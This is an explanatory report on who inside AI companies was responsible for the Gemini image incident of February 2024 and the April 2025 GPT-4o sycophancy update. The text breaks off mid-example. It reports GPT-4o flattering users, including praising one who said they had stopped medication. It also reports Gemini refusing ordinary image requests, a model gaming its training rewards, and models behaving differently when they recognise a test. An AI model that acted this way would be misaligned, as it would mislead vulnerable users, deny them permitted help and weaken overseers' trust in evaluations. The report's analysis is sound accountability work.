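# Who Was Responsible for Model Behavior? The Gemini Image, GPT-4o Sycophancy and Grok Prompt Incidents

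## How a chatbot's behavior is set and who checks it

Companies that run AI chatbots decide much of how their chatbots behave, including how warm or blunt they are, what they refuse to do, whether they admit mistakes and which way they lean on political questions. The industry calls this model behavior, as distinct from capability, which is what a model can do. Between 2024 and early 2026, three companies had to withdraw or repair behavior they had just released. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people in February 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the updated model flattered users. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to reverse changes to its chatbot Grok's instructions three times between February and July 2025, and by early 2026 it was also restricting Grok's image editing.

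After each incident, people asked whose job it had been to notice the problem. Perhaps the job belonged to neither the staff who run the product nor the staff who test it for harm. The explanation could also be simpler, such as that nobody had written the right test, the company was in a hurry, or an executive wanted the chatbot to behave that way. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how a chatbot gets its behavior and who inside a company can change it.

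### Where the behavior comes from

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This first and largest run of training is called pretraining. CSET's *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?*, an explainer from a research center at Georgetown University, gives an example. If the model gives a high probability to "the" after "to be or not to", it gets a high error score, and the training procedure adjusts it so that "be" becomes likelier next time. Pretraining gives the model its knowledge and many of the biases in its training text, but doesn't yet make it a chatbot. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives two versions of the same model a prompt from someone who is overwhelmed with work and wants advice. The version with only pretraining continues the text,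 because nothing has marked the prompt as one side of a conversation.

Research groups run pretraining, and product staff have little to do with it. The process is slow, taking up to three months according to the lecture notes *[Notes] Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (2025), though that figure is second-hand and the time probably varies a lot. Developers don't use pretraining to fix behavior problems such as rudeness in an existing chatbot.

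Post-training comes next and produces most of a chatbot's manner. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure (sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them). The company first trains the model on ideal answers that people or other models wrote. Then the model writes its own answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. One signal may measure correctness, another safety, and another whether users liked the answer. Somebody also has to decide how much each signal counts, and that decision shapes the result as much as the signals do.

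A reward meant for one feature of a chatbot can change its behavior well outside that feature. From late 2025, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", an optional personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, this reward tended to score answers containing the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, the mentions also increased at nearly the same relative rate in answers produced without the Nerdy instructions. The next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training when the researchers found the cause, so they resorted to a written instruction in Codex, the company's coding tool, to curb the habit.

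Post-training researchers usually make changes at this stage, working with the model behavior team if the company has one. Users get the changes weeks or months later. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year.

The written instruction in Codex is part of the system prompt, the standing text that a company places before the user's message. The company can change this text without retraining the model. When OpenAI was undoing its April 2025 update, staff released new system prompt text in one night, while restoring the old model took about 24 hours. A small edit can have a larger effect than its size suggests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how, on April 16, 2026, the company told Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing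 had found no problem. Broader tests afterward included one that showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

Product engineers often write system prompts, sometimes with model behavior staff. In a loosely run company, anyone with access to the file might write them. The usual safeguard is change review, which requires a second person to approve a change to code or prompts before it goes live.

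The last influence is the software around the model, which can reword a request before the model receives it, add search results or remembered facts, or filter the answer before the user sees it. Users of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 found that it wouldn't criticize China's ruling party, but CSET notes that those refusals disappeared when people downloaded the model and ran it by itself. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material, among the company's guardrails. Product engineers maintain most of this software, and trust and safety staff often look after the filters. Changes, including mistaken ones, go out as fast as any other app update. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for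 an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, and Claude seemed forgetful until the company fixed the bug on April 10. The model was the same throughout, and human and automated code reviews had both passed the change.

### The people involved

Six kinds of team appear in these incidents, though few companies have all six under these names. The product team runs the app, and its managers mostly want usage and satisfied users. Post-training researchers build the reward signals and run the training. A model behavior team, where there is one, works out what a good answer should be like. OpenAI's had roughly 14 researchers in August 2025, when the company moved it into the larger Post Training group, according to a TechCrunch report republished by Ammon News as *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. The safety team tests models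 for harm and builds safeguards. Trust and safety staff handle reports of people abusing the product and close accounts. Legal and policy staff handle liability, regulation and the company's public promises.

The boundaries between them are unclear, and many people have a say in a model's tone. In a 2026 job notice for work on personality in post-training, OpenAI wanted someone who could work with researchers, engineers, product teams, designers, outside specialists and safety staff.

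Of these terms, "safety" varies the most in meaning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of the public (such as influence operations and election interference) and loss of control over a model. The severe harms it considers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The risks it covers do not include a chatbot that agrees with everything its user says. Other staff may well be looking at flattery, but the framework's formal duties don't require anyone to.

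Team names also go out of date quickly. OpenAI moved its safety teams into research in July 2026 and had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, by September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. People still disagree about whether safety staff should be part of research or separate from it.

### Checks before release

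An offline evaluation is a fixed set of prompts that staff give a model before any user sees it, with a rule for scoring the answers. It is easy to repeat and produces a number, so it is a natural basis for decisions. But it can only catch problems that somebody has already thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further weaknesses. Evaluators often choose prompts for their difficulty, which makes them unlike what users type, and models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently in it.

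In red teaming, people deliberately try to get harmful output from the model. This helps show what a malicious user could extract, but it is much less useful for learning what an ordinary user will get without asking. Hands-on testing is less structured. Staff talk with the model and judge how it behaves, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". These can catch a fault that nobody has a name for yet, but they produce only impressions, which are easy to overrule when the metrics look fine. Finally, in an A/B test, the company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. This measures whether people like the new version, which makes it close to the worst possible test for sycophancy, because people tend to like sycophantic answers.

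These checks protect people only if someone acts on the results. A test or concern is launch-blocking if it is enough by itself to stop a release. Companies tend to reserve that status for a few serious harms, and other tests and concerns only inform whoever decides on the release.

Testing has improved since the incidents. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of bad replies with the rate after launch. When the frequency of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately hard prompts on the same categories. But the team forecast only 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a way the model had learned to game its training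 rewards, and the true rate for GPT-5.4 was 35.2. The method can find faults that nobody had listed, but people must still decide which of them matter and whether a bad result should delay a launch.

### What counts as an ownership gap

An ownership gap exists when no team has both the duty to check a kind of behavior and the authority to stop a release over it. A company might have such a gap for flattery but not for bioweapons.

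The definition requires both duty and authority because people who lack the authority can only report problems, and those who have it but no duty have no particular reason to look for them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, similarly concludes that whether safety work changes anything depends on the authority and incentives around it. Authority here means the power to hold a release until someone more senior overrules the hold. If it meant the power to make the final decision, which nearly always lies with executives, every company would have a gap everywhere. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership approves or rejects them. This leaves no gap, provided the release waits for the leadership's decision.

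Research suggests that gaps in responsibility may be common. Some product managers interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) had done little about responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. One of them, faced with so many teams and so much bureaucracy, trusted that colleagues had already given approval. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), also an interview study, found that compliance teams were often cut off from operations and so could enforce little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 12 developers and found that nine scored 25% or less on specifying who owns a risk. Only Microsoft explicitly named risk owners. These frameworks cover severe dangers, where one would expect responsibility to be assigned most clearly.

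A failure may not have a gap behind it, so here is an invented case in four versions. A company runs a tutoring chatbot, and after an update it gives scornful replies to pupils who make mistakes.

In the first version, the safety team tests for dangerous content and the product team watches usage. A safety tester notices the sneering, but it fits no category she is supposed to report, so she mentions it to a colleague over lunch. The update ships with the sneering because neither team is responsible for it, which is an ownership gap.

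Now suppose the company has a behavior team that is responsible for tone and can hold any release. The team still misses the sneer because it has no test for wrong answers; all its test prompts come from pupils who get the sum right.

Or the behavior team does find the sneer and holds the update. The head of product, who has the power to overrule the team, reads its warning memo and ships the update anyway because term starts on Monday.

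In the last version, the chief executive thinks pupils are coddled and orders a harsher tutor, which the engineers build. No check fails, because the company releases what the person in charge asked for.

Real cases are less clear-cut. A missing test may result from a gap in responsibility, since people seldom write tests for behavior that isn't their job. Learning that no test existed therefore doesn't settle much without knowing whether any team was responsible for the behavior beforehand. A warning can be similarly ambiguous. If the person who gave it had no power to hold the release, others could carry on without overruling it. Commercial pressure isn't listed as a separate version because it could play a part in any of them.

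### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each incident:

1. Who could change the behavior?
2. Who had the duty to check it?
3. Who could stop the release?
4. Who repaired it?

If the same team is the answer to both the second and third questions, there was no gap, and something else must explain the fault. The first question matters most for system prompts, where the answer may be "quite a lot of people". The fourth is useful because repairs tend to leave better evidence than reviews do. If the people who fixed a fault had no earlier duty to look for it, that suggests a gap, but only weakly, because everybody helps in an emergency.

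The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, draws similar distinctions. It makes executives who run research or products responsible for managing the risks they create. It assigns monitoring to a different executive, who must not run either. A board committee or independent body oversees both the management and the monitoring, and an internal auditor or similar officer reports on whether the arrangements are adequate. But the code covers only "systemic" risks, which would rarely include a chatbot's manner toward users.

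How well the four questions can be answered depends on the evidence, which varies a lot in quality. The best evidence is material that outsiders can inspect, such as a system prompt or the chatbot's output. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* describes how people found the line about goblins in Codex's instructions before OpenAI gave an explanation that fit it. Such material can establish what changed, but seldom who changed it. For that, the next best evidence is an internal document that the company has confirmed, like the memo behind TechCrunch's report, or a written policy from before the incident. A company's account after an incident comes from the people who know most and have most to protect, so its admissions deserve more trust than its reassurances. It also tends to use "we", which hides the divisions between teams. Outside assessors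 with inside access would help, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* dates only from November 2026, too late for these cases. Former employees who speak under their own names rank below the company's admissions, since they know the company but may have left in a quarrel. After OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers in 2026, they said others would now be afraid to raise concerns, while the company alleged a breach of trust, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported in October. Anonymous employees rank lower still, unless several reporters get the same story separately. Lawsuit claims that no court has tested rank last, because they were written to win a case.

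## Google, February 2024: Gemini's images of people

At the start of February 2024, Google gave its chatbot, then called Bard, the ability to make pictures, including pictures of people. On February 8 the company renamed it Gemini and began selling a $20-a-month version, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). Some users noticed odd pictures soon after the launch, but complaints didn't spread widely until the third week.

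On Wednesday, February 21, social media users began posting Gemini pictures that showed the American Founding Fathers, colonial figures and the pope as people of color. One user, quoted in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024), complained that asking for more historical accuracy made the results less accurate. The most notorious pictures showed people of color in Nazi German uniforms.

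Gemini also often turned down requests for pictures of white people, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). Techstrong AI, citing the New York Times, reported that Gemini refused to draw white couples but would draw Black or Chinese ones.

Some people were angry about the Nazi pictures, which they found offensive to people of color. Others, including many conservative commentators, thought Google had built a product biased against white people. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had a rival chatbot, called Gemini "woke" and "racist".

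Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people on February 22, a day after the posts began to spread widely. On February 23, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president whose division ran the app, published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He called some of the pictures inaccurate or even offensive and promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned.

### From request to picture

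Google has confirmed only parts of how Gemini handled image requests. Raghavan wrote that the app was a separate product from the company's underlying models, and that its image feature used Imagen 2, which generates pictures from written descriptions. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, built both Imagen 2 and the language models behind the chatbot, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024). Raghavan also confirmed that staff had tuned the feature to show a range of people and to avoid violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people, but he didn't explain how the tuning worked.

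One known way to get a range of people is to rewrite the user's request before the image model receives it. OpenAI seems to have done this in July 2022 with DALL-E 2, its image generator at the time. The company announced that the system would vary the people in its pictures whenever a request described a person, such as a "firefighter", without giving a race or gender. It didn't publish the mechanism, so users tried to find it by asking for a person holding a sign without specifying the sign's wording. Some of the signs contained words like "black" or "female", apparently because the software had added those words to the request.

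In February 2024, users got Gemini to print what looked like its instructions, including a line about specifying different genders and ethnicities when the user had not. Chatbots sometimes invent such text when asked for their instructions, and Google didn't confirm that this text was real, so it suggests but doesn't prove what Gemini had been told to do.

The most detailed description comes from Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, an article for the outlet Pirate Wires that relies on anonymous employees. According to the people Solana interviewed, a request went through these steps:

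1. The chat model recognizes that the user wants a picture and passes the request to a smaller language model.
2. The smaller model rewrites the request, adding details such as ethnicity and gender.
3. The image system checks the rewritten text against the standard safety policy, which covers things like self-harm, children and real people.
4. The image model draws the pictures.
5. The system checks the pictures against the same policy and returns them to the user.

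Solana's sources also said that staff trained the rewriting model on example rewrites from a larger language model, which had been given several pages of instructions about diversity. Staff used LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. If the sources are right, the tendency to add ethnicities came partly from the rewriting model's training, and deleting a sentence from a system prompt could not have reliably removed it.

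Solana is openly contemptuous of Google's diversity programs, and Google has not confirmed this account. But the technical passage is specific, and it fits both the pictures and Raghavan's description of what the tuning was for. Some kind of rewriting step very likely existed, though the details of the models involved are less certain.

### How one fix caused another fault

An image model learns from existing pictures and their captions. If most of the auto mechanics in those pictures are white men, it will tend to draw white men when a user types "show me an auto mechanic". Google didn't want that, because it has users all over the world. Raghavan gave the examples of football players and someone walking a dog, where a user might well want to see a range of people. Few people would complain about the result in Solana's example, where the rewriting model turns the mechanic into several: an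 Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench, and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat.

Now suppose the user types "show me a German soldier in 1943". The chat model passes the request along. The user hasn't mentioned race, so the rewriting model treats the soldier like the mechanic and changes the request to a Black man and an Asian woman in German uniform. (This rewrite is invented, but users posted pictures much like the ones it describes.) The safety check finds no self-harm, no child and no real person. Imagen 2 then draws what the rewritten request describes. Google had promoted it as better than its predecessor at following instructions, which in this case meant it reproduced the mistake more faithfully. The pictures also pass the final check, because it looks for unsafe content, not historical errors.

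Each part of the system did roughly what its builders wanted, except the rule for when to add variety. A rule that only checks for a stated race will handle a request for a German soldier in 1943 the same way as a request for a mechanic, even though the soldier's nationality and the date mostly settle his race. This is the first of the faults Raghavan admitted, that the tuning had failed to allow for cases that clearly shouldn't show a range of people.

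Google didn't regard the variety itself as a mistake. Jack Krawczyk, whom Android Central's *Gemini’s fiasco proves AI is moving too fast for Google* identifies as senior director of product management for Gemini Experiences, wrote on X that the company designed image generation to reflect its users around the world. He added that it would keep doing so for open-ended requests and would tune the feature further for historical ones. Somebody at Google had therefore chosen the policy deliberately, though its extension to the eighteenth century seems to have been unintended.

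The refusals need a different explanation, because a request for a white couple already names a race and the rewriting model has nothing to add. Raghavan agreed that Gemini should have honored such requests, giving "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example. He said the model had "over time" become much more cautious than Google intended and had treated harmless requests as sensitive.

For Gemini to become more cautious, somebody must have changed its training, its instructions or the filters around it, but Raghavan didn't identify the change or who made it. General caution about race also doesn't explain why Gemini would draw a Black couple but not a white one. Staff may have trained it to refuse racist requests, using examples that included many demands for white people only, but this is a guess, and Google has offered no public evidence for or against it.

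Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff the following week that both text and image responses had shown bias. Text answers don't go through the image prompt rewriter, so a bad rewriting rule can't fully explain the problem.

### Who could change it, check it and stop it

Several groups could change what users saw. Sissie Hsiao ran the Gemini app, and her team belonged to Knowledge & Information, Raghavan's division, which also included Search and Ads, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces big reorg*. Google DeepMind controlled the underlying models. It isn't clear which group owned the rewriting step, and Raghavan's post attributes every decision to "we". Solana's sources said the Responsible AI team was the step's main supporter and described Trust and Safety as more pragmatic. One person close to the work guessed that the step took up half of their engineering hours.

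Google also had a Responsible Innovation team with a duty to check products for bias. It reviewed projects against the company's AI Principles, a public list of commitments. Google's page *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* describes the team as using experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice to check that products had fair outcomes. According to SiliconANGLE, Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that Google added pictures of people only after multiple internal reviews but hadn't tested all the ways the feature might go wrong.

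It is harder to establish what those reviewers were looking for. Someone responsible for promoting fairness would naturally worry about an image generator that drew too few people of color. Drawing them in historically inaccurate settings is as much a problem of accuracy as of fairness, and accuracy sounds like the product team's job. Each group could easily have assumed that the other had checked for this problem, but no source shows that this happened.

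The evidence about who could stop the launch is weaker still, and most of it comes from one anonymous former employee quoted in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. This person said that the generative AI and image search teams had different leaders from the fairness and responsible-data teams, and that the two groups did not have to work together. The former employee also said that reviewers could ask to have a product tested, but the product team could refuse. If true, this would amount to an ownership gap. A Google spokesperson replied that these were old claims from a single former employee and misrepresented how the company launches AI products.

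The former employee's most concrete allegation also concerns an earlier launch. Before Google released Bard in 2023, reviewers called it unsafe, and Jen Gennai, then head of Responsible Innovation, allegedly edited their responses before sending the product to executives. Gennai defended the decision by saying that Bard was a preview and that previews didn't usually go through the full review steps. Whether or not the allegation is true, the Bard review took place about a year before the Gemini image incident.

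The organization chart is better evidence, because Google's later announcements confirm much of it. In February 2024 the app team reported to Raghavan, and the model builders reported to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Responsible AI teams were in Google Research, under James Manyika, and Trust and Safety was in global affairs, under Kent Walker. The only manager over all four groups was Pichai, the chief executive, so a reviewer who couldn't persuade the app team had no lower-ranking common manager to settle the disagreement. This doesn't show that any such disagreement occurred, but it makes the former employee's description easier to believe.

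The people who had built the feature also seem to have been responsible for fixing it. Krawczyk promised further tuning, and Hassabis said on February 26 that pictures of people could return within a few weeks. Hsiao gave the team time to fix the generator, according to Quartz's summary of a Wired article based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Nobody describes a separate group of reviewers stepping in, which is only weak evidence against a gap.

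### Missing test, ignored warning or haste

At a hackathon in early March 2024, Google co-founder Sergey Brin admitted that the company had "definitely messed up" on image generation, and he blamed mostly a lack of thorough testing. His account carries some weight because he had worked on Gemini himself, though he was speaking off the cuff.

Brin is surely right that the testing was inadequate. Users found the fault just by asking for images of well-known historical figures. A tester with a list of 50 historical requests would probably have found it in an afternoon. OpenAI had also been altering requests for images of people since 2022, so the risk of altering the wrong ones was not a new idea.

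Solana's sources claim that somebody warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before launch, and that the team knew its approach was making even harmless pictures worse. If so, a missing test isn't the main explanation, because staff already knew about the problem. Either someone with authority heard the warning and launched anyway, or the people who gave it had no power to delay the launch. Solana doesn't identify who gave the warning or who received it. The warning may also have been about variety in general, with no mention of historical pictures, which would fit Bloomberg's report of incomplete tests.

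The anonymous accounts also seem to conflict about Google's priorities. The former employee told Fox Business that Google had stopped caring about fairness and bias in its rush to catch up with ChatGPT. Solana's sources complained of a product team so devoted to diversity that little else got done. The accounts might concern different periods, Bard in early 2023 and the image feature a year later. Or a hurried team might have added a crude rule for diversity and skipped the careful fairness testing that would have exposed it, in which case both accounts could be true. This is only one way to reconcile them, and both sets of sources had grievances.

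Google was under pressure to move fast. It had reportedly given a team 100 days to build a competitor after ChatGPT appeared, and Hsiao described the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast". Google released the image feature a week before the new name and the paid version. But nobody has produced evidence that a manager cut short a test of this feature to meet a deadline.

Solana adds that none of the employees interviewed could name a person responsible for the failure. They described many people working on pieces of the product, rarely together, and said that the Gemini team lost or ignored offers of help from elsewhere. The Trust and Safety staff for image generation apparently didn't start from the policies the Search team had developed over many years. Although disgruntled employees at any large company might say similar things, the complaint matches the organization chart, and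 Google's staff had less reason to exaggerate about this than about politics.

Poor testing is the best-supported cause of the historical pictures. An ownership gap probably contributed to the poor testing, but the evidence for that gap comes from anonymous sources and the organization's structure. Neither explains the refusals well, because Google has never disclosed what made the model more cautious.

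### The split of the Responsible Innovation team

At the end of January 2024, just before the image feature launched, Wired reported that Google was splitting up its Responsible Innovation team. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* summarizes Wired's report that Gennai, the team's founder, had suddenly left and that 90% of the staff were moving to Trust and Safety. The team had carried out more than 500 reviews the previous year, including one of Bard. Employees worried whether Google would keep its commitments, while the company said the work would continue in a stronger form, according to BTW Media.

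No evidence connects the split to the pictures. Reviewers would have done most of their work on the image feature before the end of January, while the team still existed. Its leader's departure might have distracted them in the final weeks, but no employee has said so, even anonymously. No one has reported that a review of the feature was dropped or rushed because of the split.

The former employee who spoke to Fox Business said more broadly that reviews got worse after the Office of Compliance and Integrity and Trust and Safety absorbed the team. In this account, risk assessments shifted from a model's possible effects on users to its business risk for Google, and some reviewers lacked a technical background. Staff assigned reviews through an online form, with no alerts and usually no deadline, so a request could sit with someone who was out of the office. Responsible Innovation was already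 part of the compliance office before the January split, so some of this decline could have started early enough to affect Gemini's images of people. But the former employee didn't link any of it to a particular decision about those images.

Even an intact team might have missed the fault. Its job was to enforce Google's principles on fairness, and Krawczyk cited those same principles to defend the variety in Gemini's pictures. The reviewers might have approved of a page of diverse auto mechanics. To catch the fault, someone had to ask about history, and nothing in the team's published description suggests that this was its specialty.

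### What Google promised

Pichai emailed the staff on Tuesday, February 27. In the email, which The Star's *Google CEO blasts ‘unacceptable’ Gemini image generation failure* (2024) reproduces in full, he called the responses "completely unacceptable" and said teams were working around the clock. He promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, better evaluations and red teaming, and technical recommendations. Google confirmed the email was genuine.

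Google tied these changes directly to the incident. Pichai's mention of structure and launch processes is weak evidence that he saw problems beyond a badly tuned model, since companies in trouble often promise to improve everything, and he didn't explain which teams would change or who could stop a launch. He also told staff that Google would review what had happened, but the company doesn't appear to have published the results.

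Gemini's images of people returned later than Hassabis had predicted. Google announced a new image model, Imagen 3, at its developer conference in May, as Verdict reported, but Gemini didn't start generating people again until late August 2024, six months after the pause. Paying subscribers got the feature first. The delay suggests that Google needed to do more than change the model's instructions, or at least wanted to be very sure before trying again. Google had promised to improve the feature before restoring it, and Imagen 3 was clearly part of the return, although Google would presumably have built a successor to Imagen 2 anyway.

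### The reorganizations of 2024

During 2024, Google moved several of the teams involved, mostly citing reasons other than the pictures.

In April 2024 Pichai announced in a note, *Building for our AI future*, that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind to be closer to the people building the models. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing. Pichai wrote that the changes would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". Google was also standardizing its launch requirements for AI features and doing more red teaming and broader evaluations, partly to make answers accurate and responsive to what users had asked.

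Pichai presented the reorganization as a way to simplify decisions and work faster, continuing changes from the previous year, and didn't mention Gemini's pictures. But the new launch requirements, evaluations and red teaming closely match what he had promised in February, so the incident very likely influenced them. It is less likely to explain the staff transfers, because some of the moves into Trust and Safety were probably the same ones that Wired had described in January, before the scandal.

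The phrase about clearer responsibility is the closest Google has come to admitting an ownership problem, since it implies that responsibility had been less clear before. But chief executives say this about nearly every reorganization, and nothing in the note indicates that anything had gone wrong with Gemini.

A larger change followed on October 17, 2024, when the Gemini app team left Raghavan's division and joined Google DeepMind under Hassabis. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai said the move would improve feedback between the teams, speed up the deployment of new models and make post-training more efficient. He announced at the same time that Raghavan would stop leading the division to become Google's chief technologist, and described this as Raghavan's own decision. Google did not indicate that either change was meant to punish anyone or fix a problem.

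Even so, the October move changed who was responsible for Gemini's behavior. The people who built the app and the models, and the former Google Research staff who worked on responsible AI, now had a common boss below Pichai. That boss, Hassabis, could settle a disagreement among them about a rewriting rule. Trust and Safety remained outside his organization. Having a common boss removes one obstacle to checking a product but may create another, because the same executive now answers for both the speed of a launch and much of the work that might slow it down.

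### Who owns Gemini's behavior in 2026

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, in a restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent departures, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, as Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. So one person still leads both the app and the models. Neither account connects this change to the events of 2024.

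Below that level, Google has a role with more specific responsibility for model behavior than any identified for February 2024. *Product Manager, Persona and Behavior, GeminiApp, DeepMind*, a Google DeepMind job notice, makes the successful applicant responsible for defining the "core rulebook" for Gemini's default behavior. A reposted 2026 version from Google calls this rulebook the model specification. The manager must also maintain it, develop ways to evaluate the model's "taste" and work with engineers, researchers, designers and Trust and Safety on cases where the right behavior is unclear. A request that might or might not call for a range of people is one such case.

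This is a job for product staff rather than safety staff, though the division between them is not as sharp as their titles suggest. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for the Gemini model, previously spent five years as head of product for Responsible AI, according to her Google biography. A manager with that background may be more likely to notice a problem of fairness or accuracy, but would still need the authority to delay a release.

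Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models. Applications built on those models go through separate expert risk reviews and several other launch forums. Google also says it tested Gemini 3 for sycophancy, so its evaluations now cover more than the usual dangerous or illegal content. Its guidelines for Gemini include avoiding inaccurate output, which would cover a false depiction of the past.

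Google's testing has also grown. In 2025, a specialist red team carried out more than 350 exercises covering text, audio, images and video. Google says the team looks for unexpected risks, which is what the 2024 launch needed, but also simulates malicious users. A team that concentrates on attackers could still miss problems with ordinary requests, such as a pupil asking for a picture of the Founding Fathers for a school project.

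Google reviews models and applications separately, but the rewriting step that Solana's sources described was software between the image model and the visible app. A change to it could spoil the pictures even if the model and the app stayed the same. Google's published description doesn't make clear which review would have to approve such a change, or whether breaking the behavior rulebook would block a launch. Outsiders can therefore identify who writes the rules for Gemini's behavior more easily than who can hold back a release that breaks them.

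## OpenAI, April 2025: the GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI has disclosed far more about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o than Google did about Gemini's images. The company published two accounts within a week of starting the rollback, and in November the New York Times added a third, based on interviews with employees. The accounts agree on most of what happened but conflict on how clearly the staff who tried the new model had warned about it, which affects who was responsible.

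### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. It expected users to find the change subtle. Its release notes described better problem-solving in science and math, changes to when the model saved memories about a user, and a more proactive way of guiding conversations. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI gave no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025).

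Users noticed the flattery at once. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) recounts that when one user asked about a joke business selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Another user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). Some of the people posting these exchanges were only pretending to have delusions, but ChatGPT could easily have given the same answer to someone who was really ill, and about 500 million people were using it each week.

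By Saturday Altman had admitted that the model "glazes too much", or flatters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). On Sunday night he wrote that the "last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy and flattery* (2025). He blamed more than one update, but OpenAI later withdrew only the most recent.

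Late that night, staff changed the system prompt. OpenAI didn't publish the wording, but a user had extracted both versions. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt told the model to try to match the user's "vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on Monday that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, which made the line about vibes seem to be the cause. OpenAI later said it wasn't, and outside observers reported that the line was much older than the update. The problem came from training, and the new prompt was a temporary fix.

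A prompt could only partly fix the flattery. Joanne Jang, the head of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, told Reddit users that system prompts were too blunt a tool for something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully, VentureBeat reported. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, first for free users and then, on Tuesday, for paying users.

### How the changes combined

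OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out that Tuesday. It was short and mainly blamed too much attention to short-term user feedback. The longer report of May 2 explained how that could happen.

For an update like this one, researchers test many small adjustments to post-training separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model and evaluate that model for launch. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped tip the model toward sycophancy when combined with the others.

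The main suspected cause was an additional reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a user might give one because the answer was right or because it was pleasant to hear. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It didn't disclose what the primary signal measured or how much weight the new one had.

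Here is an invented example with invented numbers. A user shows ChatGPT a plan for a restaurant that will probably fail. One possible answer is frank about the rent, which the restaurant could never cover. The other is flattering and calls the plan bold. The frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

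- Frank answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
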